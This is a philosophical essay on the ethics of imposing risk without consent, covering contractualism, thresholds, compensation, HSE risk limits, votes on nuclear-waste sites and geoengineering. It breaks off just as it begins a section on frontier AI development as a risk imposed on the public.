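Whether the ex post approach rules out the experiment depends on how much weight it gives to improbable deaths. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) describes a strict version that gives a possible death its full weight however unlikely it is. That version would rule out the experiment, but it would also rule out driving to the shops. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2015) argues that principles which refuse to add up harms work only in a few odd cases, and would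 forbid all action if we applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

Rüger suggests that, in the case of the miners, people who reason ex post should consider how likely it is that enough of the others will die to outweigh Jones's claim. Of the two fuel projects, the additive is almost certain to kill someone and so give rise to a complaint, while the experiment has only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. If we apply Rüger's suggestion to them, the experiment is much easier to justify than the additive, even though only the experiment could realistically kill everyone.

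We could avoid this result by treating risks alike whenever the expected number of deaths is the same. Zameska argues that contractualists can't accept this rule in general, because they think we owe justification only to people who actually exist. On this view, firing at someone with a revolver that has a bullet in one of its six chambers is worse than destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. But all eight billion people exist whichever project goes ahead, so we can't use this argument to decide whether the additive and the experiment are morally different.

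### What the comparison leaves out

One obvious difference is that the experiment could end human history. If the additive kills 8,000 people, their families can mourn them and others can finish their work, but if the experiment goes wrong, no one is left to do either and no one is born afterwards. Scanlon's test has trouble accounting for this because it considers only objections that individuals have on their own behalf, and people who never exist can't object. But Scanlon intended his theory to cover only part of morality, so he could say that extinction would be terrible for other reasons.

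Rethink Priorities reaches a similar conclusion about charity. Ex ante, each person has only a weak claim to a donation that slightly reduces the risk of extinction, and a poor family at risk of malaria has a much stronger claim to mosquito nets. This reasoning is more plausible for deciding whom to help than whom to endanger. There would be no danger if the company cancelled its experiment, so its choice is different from deciding whether to rescue people from an asteroid.

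The projects also differ in that the company could compensate the families of people the additive kills, but couldn't compensate anyone for the end of the world. *Bolton v Stone* left open whether a club that was right to keep playing might still owe something to the rare person it hurts. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of risky but useful practices should receive compensation. If all that matters is that each person had acceptable prospects beforehand, the unlucky ones seem to have no complaint.

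The source of the one-in-a-million figure may also matter. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only when the risk is objective, not when it merely reflects our ignorance. Suppose a gene already determines who will react to the additive. On this proposal, about 8,000 people have a full-strength complaint, even though none of them knows it. The laws of physics may similarly have settled already whether the experiment is deadly. In that case either everybody has a full-strength complaint or nobody does, so the proposal gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to run the experiment.

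### People who would accept different risks

All these calculations assume that people weigh risks in the same way. Some people would take a one-in-a-million chance of death for slightly cheaper fuel, and others wouldn't. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) objects that some people could therefore reasonably reject contractualists' limits on risk. It recommends working out the population's average attitude to risk and permitting only risks below that level.

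However, a rule based on the average can permit risks that many people would refuse. Suppose three neighbours would accept risks of up to one, two and nine in a million. The average is four in a million, so this rule would permit a risk of three in a million, which two of the three would refuse.

The philosopher Lara Buchak gives cautious people more protection. As Mogensen (2024) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, she thinks that if you are choosing for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should assume he is as cautious as a person can reasonably be. In her theory, a cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, for instance by squaring the probability of doing better. Anyone who breathes the additive has a 0.999999 chance of surviving it, which squared is about 0.999998. Such a person therefore treats a one-in-a-million risk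 of death as if it were two in a million, and wants 42 minutes' worth of benefit instead of 21.

When a decision affects many people, we could apply this caution to each person's prospects or to the total number of deaths. If we apply it to each person's prospects, the additive and the experiment are again equally bad. If we apply it to the total, the additive still counts as roughly 8,000 deaths, because the number hardly varies, but the experiment counts as about 16,000. Applying it to the total therefore partly accounts for the feeling that it is worse to stake everybody on a single event.

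Mogensen argues, though, that respect for people's attitudes to risk supports considering each person's prospects separately. Someone who looks only at total welfare can end up choosing an option that every affected person thinks is worse for herself, which seems to fail to respect them. But we can't consider each person's prospects in this way when a choice affects who will ever exist, as the experiment does. A person who wouldn't exist in some of the possible outcomes has no level of welfare in them, so we can't say what her prospects are. Mogensen concludes that this kind of respect may be largely irrelevant to choices about the distant future.

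Attitudes to risk matter less when people can make separate choices. A cautious boxer can stay out of the ring while Marcus and Lee fight, but the experiment puts cautious people at risk along with everyone else. If one refusal were enough to stop the experiment, one refusal could presumably stop almost anything that carries a small risk to everyone. If the company goes ahead anyway, it can't truthfully tell the people who would have refused that they would have agreed, however accurately it surveys their attitudes.

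## Everyday risks that nobody consented to

If one cautious person's refusal could stop a dangerous experiment, it could also stop other people from driving. Anyone who drives to work puts pedestrians in some danger. An airliner could crash into any of the houses beneath it, and a gas boiler might explode and bring down the wall next door. Nobody asks all the people at risk for their consent. So if people have a claim against others exposing them to risk, and only their own consent can remove that claim, nearly everything we do wrongs somebody.

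Robert Nozick raised this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, and philosophers now call it the problem of paralysis. In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) examines two possible solutions, a threshold and a duty to compensate. He concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can specify how much risk infringes it. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) is more hopeful, but agrees that an unqualified right would drastically restrict what people could do.

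A risk can wrong someone even if it never ends in harm, so we can't excuse everyday risks just because they turn out harmless. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) gives a persuasive example. A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire and the stranger never finds out, but the man has still badly wronged him, and anyone watching would have been justified in using force to prevent it. Stephen Perry, a legal philosopher whom Steigleder discusses, also thinks that imposing a risk can infringe someone's rights, though he gives some support to the view that a risk wrongs nobody unless it ends in harm. Suppose a toxin in the air at work makes a quarter of the exposed men ill. Each man either has the constitution that makes him vulnerable or doesn't, so the 25 per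 cent figure reflects our ignorance and adds nothing to what happens to him.

People therefore seem to have a claim against some risks and not others. Two cases help to distinguish them. In the first, Tom drives carefully to work through a town where Joan, who has never owned or wanted a car, walks to the shops. In the second, a factory's fumes give each of the 2,000 people in a nearby village a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by them in any year, or one death every fifty years on average. The factory sells everything abroad, its owner and staff live in another county, and the villagers gain nothing from it.

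### Risks too small to count

The natural reply is that a risk wrongs someone only if it exceeds a certain level. Lord Reid said something similar in Miss Stone's case. Suppose the level is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. Tom's driving exposes Joan to far less than that, while the factory exposes each villager to ten times that level. So Tom may drive, and the factory must clean up its fumes or close.

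This looks right, but it depends on a single firm making all the fumes. If 200 workshops made them instead, each would give a villager a 1 in 20 million chance of dying. None would wrong anybody, yet the villagers would be in just as much danger. Tom benefits in the same way. Road accidents in Great Britain have lately killed around 1,600 people a year, or roughly one person in 40,000, which makes the roads more dangerous than the factory, but no careful driver comes near the threshold alone.

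A threshold can also give people a reason to spread a danger among more people. Smith takes an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into the pond he shares with a neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harmful exposure. If he tips it into the river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two probabilities, he wrongs somebody only if he uses the pond. But if the risks are independent, the chance that he harms at least one person by using the river is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

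Nozick doubted that the natural-rights tradition had any principled way to decide which probabilities of harm are too small to infringe someone's rights. In that tradition, even stealing a pin infringes the owner's rights. If no theft is too small to infringe rights, it isn't clear why some probabilities of harm should be.

Of Smith's cases, the hardest for a threshold view to handle also involves a revolver. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000, and the man chooses at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The sleeping stranger's chance of dying is now 1 in 600,000. This is below the threshold, but it would still be wrong for the man to pull the trigger.

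McCarthy drops the threshold. He holds that every risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement, as when you take somebody else's medicine because you will die without it. On this view, the river involves a million infringements and the pond only one. But making toast also infringes the neighbours' rights, because it puts them at a tiny risk of fire. Smith objects that if wanting toast is enough to justify infringing a right, the right can't be worth much. McCarthy's view also lets the factory owner argue that his infringements are justified, since he has reasons too, and some are stronger than wanting toast.

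Smith's own answer is to distinguish two kinds of risk. If Tom killed Joan, we would want to know what had gone wrong, perhaps with the brakes or because of a patch of ice. If the man with the revolver killed the stranger, nothing would need explaining, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. Smith argues that we have a right that others not do things that would make harm to us a fairly normal outcome, meaning one that needs no special explanation, even if it would be rare.

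This works well for the fumes, because they can kill a villager without anything going wrong, even when they are divided among 200 workshops. It works less well for a factory that gives off no fumes but might blow up, because an explosion always has some special explanation, even at a badly run plant that has one every ten years. Smith allows that we might have a second right, against high probabilities of harm, which would cover the badly run plant. But someone would then have to decide what probability is too high.

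Steigleder instead considers how a general rule about each kind of risk would affect people. Banning some risks would take too much freedom from everyone, while permitting others would harm people's well-being too much, so imposing those requires a sufficient reason. Making toast clearly belongs to the first kind and emitting poisonous fumes to the second. Driving is harder to classify, because most people would strongly object to a ban, but unrestricted driving would kill a great many people.

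### Paying for the damage

The other solution Holm examines is to let people impose risks as long as they compensate anyone whose rights they infringe. Tom has insurance, so if he breaks Joan's leg, his insurer pays. The factory could likewise compensate a villager who falls ill.

Paying the Millers for the cricket balls didn't turn their refusal into permission. But a claim about risk might be conditional. Perhaps Joan can demand only that anyone who endangers her be ready to pay for the damage. If so, Tom meets her claim by being insured, and he needs no waiver. This is believable for dented cars and broken windows. If the fumes only dirtied the washing, and the owner paid every laundry bill promptly, the villagers might have little left to complain about.

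Nozick noticed that paying people in full for their injuries does not compensate them for the fear of being injured. People who know that others are allowed to injure them if they pay compensation will be afraid, including those who are never injured and so have nothing to claim for. Joan probably doesn't worry much about Tom, but the villagers may worry a good deal about the factory.

The owner could offer to pay everybody for the risk itself. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers from work, put the value of preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001. At that rate, each villager would get £10 a year for a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of dying. But HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* uses the figure to judge whether safety measures are worth their cost, and warns that it is not the appropriate compensation for a death. A villager could also refuse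 the £10, just as Ruth could refuse Nora's £7,000.

Nozick thought that compensation should sometimes go to the person who creates the risk. If others forbid a man with epilepsy to drive because he *might* hurt someone, they should compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis. The idea is humane, but it wouldn't help the factory owner much, because a ban on releasing fumes over a village only takes away something most people do without.

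### Risks that people impose on each other

In 1972 the American legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a different test in an article, "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory". He argued that people have a right to damages if they are injured by a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they impose on whoever injured them. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, neither can recover damages just because the other's plane hit his. A householder poses no comparable risk to pilots, so if a plane crashes into her roof, she can recover damages even if the pilot flew faultlessly.

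Ordinary driving passes this test among drivers because Tom endangers the others about as much as they endanger him, unless he drives drunk. Joan might make him swerve into a wall, but she is much less dangerous to him than he is to her. If the test is applied strictly, Tom must therefore pay for any injury he causes her, even if he was driving carefully. The villagers impose no similar risk on the factory owner, so he must pay for any injury he causes them.

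These are sensible results, but Fletcher was asking who should pay after an accident. Whether people may take the risk at all is a separate question, and equal risks alone can't settle it. Suppose two neighbours each play Russian roulette on the other while he is asleep. The risks are equal, but each man wrongs the other. Likewise, Marcus couldn't make it permissible to punch commuters by letting them punch him. If it matters that drivers endanger each other equally, that must be partly because driving is worth having.

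### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson includes this benefit in his test. His *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) begins with a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, one that holds unless something overrides it. Social life would be impossible if nothing ever did, so he looks for exceptions. He allows one when exposing a person to a risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, each of us lets others drive, which endangers us, in exchange for being allowed to drive ourselves. Most of us are better off this way than if everybody stayed at home.

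The two sides of the exchange need not match, so Joan can benefit without owning a car. Lorries bring food to her shops, and an ambulance would come if she fell. This makes Tom's driving easier to justify to her than it was under Fletcher's test. But the system must also be fair. If the council sent all the heavy traffic down Joan's street to keep the richer streets quiet, she could object even if she was still better off with roads than without them.

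Hansson requires an advantage for each person exposed to a risk. The factory fails this test because the villagers bear the risk and get nothing for it. The gains to the factory's foreign customers don't change this, even though they are far larger than the villagers' losses.

The owner might reply that the villagers use medicines and paint from factories near other people's villages, so they gain from the system as a whole. This reply has some merit. If every district took its share of unpleasant factories, a village that refused to have one would seem to be taking the benefits without sharing the burden. But the owner would have to show that districts really do share the burden, and a village that already has the rubbish dump and the abattoir may well have more than its share. He would also have to show that the system needs these fumes, not just that he wants to save the price of a filter.

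Another difficulty is who decides what counts as an advantage. Joan might sincerely prefer a world without cars, even after someone explains the benefits of ambulances. Hansson doubts that a whole public can give informed consent, and his test doesn't require her agreement. The test replaces consent, so it is only as convincing as the claim that she is better off. That claim is very strong for roads in general but much weaker for, say, late-night racing on a public road, which benefits almost nobody except the racers.

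### Chosen and unchosen risks in figures

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much it matters to people whether they choose a risk. In an article in *Science*, he used historical figures to compare deaths per hour of exposure with an estimate of the benefit in money. Some of the risks were voluntary, such as skiing and hunting, and others were largely outside people's control, such as those from the electricity supply. For similar benefits, people appeared to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. Starr also thought that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

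Starr's exact figures have not held up well. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked his data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions used. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people directly about thirty activities and technologies. The respondents generally thought the existing risks were too high, so history is a poor guide to what people find acceptable. Later work by the same group found that choice does affect which risks people accept, but so do familiarity, a sense of control and the potential for catastrophe.

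A more basic problem is that Starr's method treats living with a risk as accepting it. This is reasonable for skiing, because people who dislike the danger can stay off the mountain. For an involuntary risk, it is the same mistake as saying that Hume's sleeping passenger accepts the captain's rule by staying aboard. At most, Starr measured what societies had allowed to happen to people, which does not show that those people had agreed to it.

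HSE makes a much smaller distinction. Under its guidelines, no substantial group of workers should face more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a large part of their working lives. The limit for the public, who may have to bear a risk for the sake of society as a whole, is 1 in 10,000 a year. For both groups, HSE regards an annual risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

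So workers, who at least took the job and get paid for it, may face ten times as much risk as the neighbours, not 1,000 times as much. Even a willing worker can't normally agree to more than the upper limit, because HSE treats risks above it as unacceptable whatever the benefits. The lower boundary is the same whether or not anybody chose the risk.

The villagers' risk of 1 in 100,000 falls in the middle region. The owner would have to fit a filter if one was reasonably practicable, but he would not have to show that the factory benefited the villagers, because society's wider interest could be enough to justify the risk. A risk can therefore be tolerable under HSE's limits and still fail Hansson's test.

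HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". If everyone in a town of 50,000 faced the maximum public risk, five of them would die each year, and there would be an outcry long before anyone calculated the rate. Actual risks at work are also far below the limit. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, reports 126 worker deaths in Britain in 2025/26, or 0.37 per 100,000 (about 1 in 270,000). But averages can hide unfairness. In the late 1990s, gas killed only about one person in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still acted firmly against landlords who saved money by skipping safety checks, because their tenants faced much more than the average risk.

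The limits remain in use. HSE's current page says that the framework, first published in 1988, has not changed and that HSE still relies on it. The way the nuclear industry applies it is changing. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that the industry has become too cautious. Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year for the public from a nuclear site, although the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government promised an expert panel to define the framework's terms for the industry, but did not change the framework or the legal dose limits. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that clarification of the risk definitions was over 90 days late by the end of September. ONR is also revising its own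 principles. Its consultation document (ONR, 2026) proposes replacing numerical targets with "risk indicators", and *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (ONR, 2026) says the final version is expected in December 2026.

### When nobody can repay the harm

Cars kill people too, and no insurer can compensate a dead pedestrian. So the chance of an irreversible harm can't be enough to make an activity impermissible, or Tom wouldn't be allowed to drive. But since Joan can't be compensated if she dies, Tom's insurance can't justify the risk of death to her. The benefits she gets from the roads while she is alive must justify it. The factory gives the villagers no such benefits, so once compensation fails, its owner has no other way to justify the risk to them.

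If the fumes kill a woman in the village, the owner can pay her husband. He has lost a great deal and may have a claim of his own, but paying him doesn't compensate her for losing her life. An explosion that killed the whole village might leave nobody to pay. Even if some villagers survived, the damage might come to more than the firm is worth, and they would bear the rest of the loss, however sincerely the owner had promised to cover it.

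The benefits of exchanging risks also take time to arrive. Joan receives hers over decades, through services such as deliveries and ambulances, but a child killed by a car at the age of four has received hardly any. Frick would say that the child's prospects were good beforehand, and this may be enough to justify having roads. The child's small share of the benefits is still a reason to build roads so that fewer drivers hit children, and not to treat the exchange as a complete justification for the risk.

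Some risks can't be exchanged. If we bury nuclear waste today, we impose a risk on whoever lives above it in 500 years, and they can't endanger us in return. We could leave them a fund for repairs, but they will have had no say in its size, and we will have used up the electricity. When the evidence is uncertain, HSE's framework is stricter about harms that would be irreversible or could affect future generations. HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

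HSE is also stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once. For a hazard such as a chemical plant beside a housing estate, it proposes that an accident killing fifty or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It warns that this criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites, so any extension is speculative. But if the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed all eight billion people alive would be intolerable above 1 in 800 billion a year. The reactor experiment carried a chance of one in a million, which is 800,000 times higher, although for each individual that risk is at the boundary of what HSE calls broadly acceptable. If the experiment went wrong, nobody would be left to receive compensation or to impose risks on others in return.

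## Whether a vote or a licence can stand in for each person's consent

The factory owner might show the villagers a licence and argue that they agreed to the fumes, because an elected government issued it and they had votes like everyone else. Governments approve dams, airports and waste dumps on much the same basis, since they could hardly get consent from every person affected.

### Why the clinic is a poor model

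Since the 1980s, some writers on engineering have proposed that people should give informed consent to the risks of technology, as patients do to the risks of surgery. In a 2006 article, Sven Ove Hansson argued that this would not work for large projects.

A surgeon knows whose consent she needs, but nobody could list everyone a new chemical plant will affect, because the wind changes and families move in and out of the area.

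A patient can also stop a treatment by refusing it. If everyone near the plant had the same power, one refusal would stop the plant. People could also veto each other's activities, as Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. You could stop me from driving through your town, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates".

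One objection to informed consent is that it comes too late. By the time anyone asks the public, the plan is finished and people can only accept or reject it. This matters less in medicine, because hardly anyone disputes the purpose of treating the sick. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, gives the example of people who opposed 3G phone masts. They complained in a leaflet that the old masts were good enough for messages and that the new ones would only serve people addicted to games. Asking them where to put the masts would not have addressed this complaint. Asveld concludes that technology needs a fuller procedure than medicine, but one that gives each individual less power to decide.

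Hansson accepted that a company may be able to get informed consent from its customers and employees, because it deals with them one at a time. The factory's workers could therefore consent to breathing the fumes, if they had a decent choice, but their consent wouldn't cover the villagers.

### A say in proportion to the stake

In 2009 the philosopher Jukka Varelius replied that Hansson's point about vetoes doesn't rule out informed consent for groups. He argued that vetoes are sometimes appropriate, and that where they are not, a person's power over a decision should depend on how much she has at stake. For example, he thought it would be odd for a landowner to have a veto over a field that means nothing to her when other people can survive only by using it.

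Suppose we let the factory's 30,000 foreign customers vote on the fumes along with the 2,000 villagers. The customers would save a few pounds each, while the villagers' lives are at risk, so we give each customer one vote and each villager ten. The customers win by 30,000 to 20,000. If we give each villager twenty votes, the village wins by 40,000 to 30,000. The result depends on how many votes each villager gets. Somebody has to choose that number, and the factory's owner will want it to be low.

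Even if we could agree on the number, enough people with small stakes would still outvote a few with large ones. Enough of Scanlon's football viewers could keep Jones on the electric wires this way. Varelius's proposal is a sensible way to share power over a decision a group is entitled to make. But if each villager has a claim against the fumes, they do not waive it by losing a weighted vote.

### What an election adds

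People can consent through a representative, as a boxer does through his manager. The boxer can tell the manager which fights to refuse, or sack him. The owner might mean that the villagers consented through their member of parliament, but a villager has much less control over her representative. She may have voted for somebody else, she can't dismiss the member on her own, and the election may have been about schools and taxes, years before anyone mentioned a factory.

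Even a voter who chose the winner does not, by voting, agree to everything the winner will do. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) argues that people always consent to something under a particular description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to its consequences. For instance, someone can agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news if nobody explained what a positive result would mean.

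Or the owner might mean that the villagers took part in a fair procedure and lost. This argument is more promising because it doesn't depend on their having said yes. Suppose Joan's town is considering whether to add fluoride to its water to protect people's teeth. The town has only one water supply, so the decision must be the same for everybody. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* recommends leaving such decisions to local and regional democratic procedures. Joan votes against fluoride and loses. Her vote counted as much as anyone else's, and if she sabotaged the pumps, she would be treating her own opinion as worth more than those of all her neighbours together. So she seems to have a duty to put up with the result, although she never consented to it.

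That duty doesn't mean the town as a whole has consented. Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, points out that patients can't authorise another patient's treatment by voting for it. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin) had argued that fluoridation isn't paternalistic, because it serves the majority who want it. Grill replies that it still restricts the minority's options against their will.

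Grill also shows that the size of the majority can be irrelevant. If people with an unhealthy habit oppose a ban on it, and others who hardly ever indulge in it support the ban for the first group's good, it makes no difference whether there are a thousand supporters or a million. Similarly, if a million city-dwellers vote to put a waste dump beside a distant village, their votes add nothing to the village's consent.

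A fair vote on the water can bind Joan because the decision belongs to the whole town. If her neighbours voted by 900 to one to let Marcus punch her, he still would have no right to, even though she had the same vote as everyone else. A vote on the fumes falls somewhere between these cases. If every district had to take an unpleasant factory in turn, a vote about whose turn came next would be like the vote on fluoride. But a vote to spare one owner the price of a filter is more like the vote to let Marcus punch Joan.

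Finally, the owner might mean only that the law won't stop him. That can be true without weakening the villagers' moral complaint. In a ruling reported in October 2026, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal upheld the approval of a site for radioactive waste near Chalk River. Under the United Nations declaration on Indigenous peoples' rights, states should not allow hazardous waste on those peoples' lands without their free, prior and informed consent. The court held that the declaration does not automatically prevail over inconsistent Canadian law, as Mach (2026) reports in *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*. It also held, according to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026), that the nuclear regulator had no expanded duty to consult the Kebaowek First Nation. The ruling settles what the regulator owed the nation in Canadian law, but it doesn't show that the nation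 agreed to the site or that it has no reason to complain.

### Asking a town to take nuclear waste

Canada has asked for much more than a licence in choosing where to bury its used nuclear fuel. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a non-profit responsible for the fuel, began looking for a site in 2010. It said it would build only where the hosts were informed and willing. According to TimminsToday's *Northern First Nation votes yes to nuclear waste site*, both the municipality and the local First Nation had to approve. Each community could veto the site but individual residents could not, so the process avoided Hansson's stalemate.

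One of the possible hosts was Ignace, a township in northwestern Ontario. NWMO's *Township of Ignace confirms it is a willing host community* describes a vote open to residents aged 16 and over, and a volunteer committee that considered the results and advised the council. The council declared the township willing in July 2024. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, a community of about 1,100 people, held its own referendum and announced in November that its members had voted yes. Ten days later, NWMO named the two communities as hosts (*The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada's deep geological repository*, 2024).

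The Canadian Press' *Northern Ontario First Nation says yes in referendum* (2024) reports that South Bruce, the municipality at the rival site in the south of the province, had also voted yes in a referendum, but only narrowly. That site also needed the agreement of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, which was still considering whether to give it.

The people in Ignace who voted no have not consented to anything. But they lost a vote after more than a decade of discussion, on a question that needed one answer for the whole township. The waste also exists already, so leaving it in temporary storage would endanger people too. In these respects, their situation is more like Joan's in the fluoride case than the villagers' in the fumes case.

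It is less clear what the two communities agreed to. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation (2024) stated that its yes vote "does not signify approval of the project", only willingness to start the next phase of environmental and technical studies, which might take a decade. By O'Neill's reasoning, agreeing to the studies isn't agreeing to the repository, so the nation could properly say no later if it still had the power to.

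That power is now in doubt. In September 2026 the federal government gave notice that it might designate the repository a project of national interest (Hutka 2026, *Ottawa Flags Ignace Nuclear-Waste Repository as Possible National-Interest Project*). A campaign group opposed to the repository says in a statement republished by nuclear-news that designation would guarantee approval even without good evidence of safety. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, a vote to find out whether the site is suitable will have helped bring about a repository that nobody can refuse.

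The nearby city of Dryden was not one of the hosts and never had a veto. In October its council announced that it would formally ask the government not to designate the project.

In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, a Finnish municipality that already had nuclear reactors, voted by 20 to 7 to accept a repository. *Selecting the Site*, published by Posiva, the company that runs the project, records that the municipality had a right of veto and that Parliament ratified the decision the following year by 159 votes to 3. The government had to decide separately whether the repository was in "the overall interest of society", a test set out in the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2001). The project needed both a favourable decision on that question and Eurajoki's agreement.

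Approval was unusually easy to get in Eurajoki. Jalonen (2014) explains the vote partly by saying that local people were used to nuclear plants, benefited from them, trusted them and expected jobs. A government that searched long enough for a willing host might find people who like the project or people who badly need the money, and the vote alone wouldn't show which.

### Changing the climate for everybody

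Geoengineering is deliberate intervention in the climate to counter climate change. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight back into space. This would affect everyone in the world, so there is no single community, like Ignace, that could be asked for consent.

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong (2016) considers whether any kind of consent could make a decision to use geoengineering legitimate. Explicit consent would have to come from billions of people who can't opt out, and from others who aren't born yet. We might infer consent from the risks people already accept, as Chauncey Starr did, but nobody knows the probabilities well enough to make the comparison. The experts who made it would also be deciding for everyone else. Hypothetical consent requires assumptions about what reasonable people want, but reasonable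 people disagree about what sort of world is worth living in.

Wong argues that the kind of consent people demand depends on their idea of democracy. Those who want citizens to take part directly tend to insist on explicit consent, while those who trust elected representatives may settle for hypothetical consent to the institutions. He describes an approach that chooses the kind of consent to suit the circumstances, so other kinds may be preferable where explicit consent is too difficult to get. This seems too accommodating. If a billion people are too many to ask, that is a reason to look for another justification without calling it consent.

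Wong separates two questions that the factory owner treated as one. The first is whether a legitimate institution made the decision, and the second is whether anyone can justify the risk to the particular people who bear it. Even when a legitimate institution made the decision, the risk to those people may still need to be justified.

David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer once wanted informed consent for geoengineering research, but they changed their minds in 2013. They proposed that decisions are legitimate if they come from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No existing body fits this description well. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and many of the governments represented there don't answer to their own citizens.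 If votes were proportional to population, Tuvalu would have practically no say, although rising seas threaten most of its land. Varelius could give it extra votes because it has more at stake, but every country would argue that it had a lot at stake too.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that solar geoengineering can go ahead without the consent of the main contributors to the emissions it is meant to counteract. The argument has some force, because a country that did much of the damage is badly placed to forbid the repair. But it relies on what people forfeit by their conduct, so it does not justify overriding the refusals of countries that have emitted very little. It is also hard to apply to children in high-emitting countries, who have caused hardly any of the damage.

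### People no electorate can speak for

A vote can't settle who is entitled to vote, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in it. A common answer, which Wong finds behind the leading principles for geoengineering, is that everybody affected should have a say. That brings back Hansson's difficulty of working out who is affected.

A vote is an even weaker substitute for consent when the harm crosses a border. Suppose Nora's town votes to let her laundry pollute the stream, and Ruth's trout farm is just across the boundary. Even if the vote was fair, Ruth had no part in it, and the townspeople have no more authority over her claim than the league of pickpockets has over a commuter's wallet.

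Ignace let even sixteen-year-olds vote, but a six-year-old there will probably live with the repository longer than any voter. Her parents can vote with her in mind, but they may also think about their jobs.

People who don't exist yet can't appoint anyone, give instructions or dismiss a representative who ignores them. Finnish Energy's *Safely in the ancient bedrock* (2023) explains that Finland's repository has to withstand future ice ages. Eurajoki's council will be long gone by then. A parliament could appoint a guardian to argue for future people, which might well improve decisions, but the guardian would be looking after their interests rather than passing on their consent.

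A majority also may not give away certain claims, even when everyone affected can vote. Norman Daniels, whom Grill quotes, objects to treating a minority's autonomy as "a privilege so easily suspended at majority whim". A boxer can accept a serious risk of brain damage for himself, but a town can't accept it for one of its residents. HSE's upper limits give people some protection of this kind, since a vote in favour of a factory wouldn't make a risk above those limits acceptable.

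### More than a form of words

Public bodies often ask for people's opinions without giving them any power over the decision. In *Beyond the hindrances*, Fernandes-Jesus, Seixas and Carvalho (2019) report little evidence that public consultations let citizens influence decisions, and say that most have been top-down and pro forma. If a council has already signed the contract when it opens its consultation, the responses can't authorise anything.

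For a vote to do better, the voters have to understand what a yes would commit them to and what it would leave open, which the Wabigoon Lake statement spelled out. They also need someone other than the promoter to tell them about the dangers. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue that imbalances of power and information have made it increasingly uncertain whether consent serves people's autonomy at all. A village that must rely on the factory owner's chemists to learn about the dangers is an example of such an imbalance.

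The voters also need real alternatives. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) observe in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* that being able to reflect on a choice can't make up for not having one. If a government tells a town to accept a waste dump or lose its school, a yes vote shows mainly that people want the school. Saying no should leave the town no worse off than if nobody had asked. Hansson's complaint about ready-made plans suggests a further test of whether people could have proposed something different, such as a filter, another site or a smaller project.

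They must also be able to stop the project while stopping it still makes a difference. With buried waste, they could in principle do this until the tunnels are sealed. With sulphate particles, that chance may end much sooner. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. If the spraying had gone on for decades while greenhouse gases built up, a sudden halt would bring back most of the suppressed warming within a decade or two. The voters' grandchildren might therefore be afraid to stop the spraying, even though the voters themselves had been free to refuse it.

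## Frontier AI development and a public that never joined

A handful of companies are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Much of this is ordinary competition. If Google takes a customer from OpenAI, it harms OpenAI without wronging it, as Nora harms Owen. But some people who build these systems think one of them could kill everybody, including people who have never used one. Spraying sulphate into the upper atmosphere would also affect the whole world, but that is still only a proposal, while the AI companies are already building their systems.

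### What each group has agreed to

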